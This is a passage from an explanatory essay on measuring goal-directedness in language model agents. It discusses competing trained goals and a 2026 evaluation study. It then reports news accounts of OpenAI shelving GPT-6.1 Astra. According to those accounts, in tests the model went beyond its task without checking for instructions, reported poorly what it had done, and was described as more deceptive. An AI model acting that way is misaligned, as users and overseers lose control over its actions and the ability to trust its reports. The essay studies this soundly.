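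The models may still have had goals. Their developers may have trained them to keep answers short or finish jobs promptly, and those aims would compete with the request for a tall tower. A model could hold both goals and act on only one, as someone who wants to lose weight may still eat a second piece of cake. The score measures only how much the request guided a model's choices and doesn't count other influences on them.

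It is also a mistake to treat a system's inability to pursue a goal as indifference to it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers tried to avoid this by changing an agent's environment without making the task easier or harder. The agent coped well with these changes, but it did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A small model's failure to pursue a goal is therefore ambiguous unless someone has checked that it can do the task.

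In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to do complex work with little human help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But it didn't meet OpenAI's standard for staying within what users had authorised, or for telling them what it had done.

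In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its task without checking for further instructions, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous model in two unnamed safety evaluations. All three articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report, and none gives figures.

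A user who asks for a piece of work normally wants the model to finish it, stay within certain limits and report honestly. Astra apparently became better at finishing and worse at the other two, so its greater persistence did not mean that it held its user's whole goal. A model this capable could presumably understand a written limit on its work, but the articles don't describe a test of this, and some of its failures could have come from misjudging where the limits were.
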